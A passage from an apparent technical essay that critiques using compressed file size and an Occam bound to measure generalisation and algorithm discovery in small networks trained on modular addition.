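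DeMoss and colleagues link compression to generalisation theoretically with a version of the Occam bound, in which the compressed size limits the generalisation gap. For small tables, though, the compressed file must be tiny for the bound to be useful. With 3,831 training pairs and 95 per cent confidence, the simple form of the bound falls below 1 only if the file is shorter than about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. To guarantee a gap of at most 25 percentage points, the file would have to fit in 86 bytes. The guarantee also covers only the simplified network, which may be much worse than the original. In most of the comparisons, DeMoss and colleagues let the loss change by up to 1, and a network with an average loss of 1 typically gives the right answer a probability of only about 37 per cent.

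A small file also does not show that a network has found an algorithm in Furman's sense. A few lines of Python could print every weight in the full lookup table for addition modulo 113, which has an outgoing weight of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, because the answers follow a simple rule. By the standard of the shortest possible description, this table is nearly as simple as the Fourier network. An ordinary compressor might well produce a much larger file for the table, but partly because it missed some patterns. Description length distinguishes a network that adds from one that has memorised 3,831 examples, because they compute different functions, but it is much less useful for distinguishing two networks that both add.
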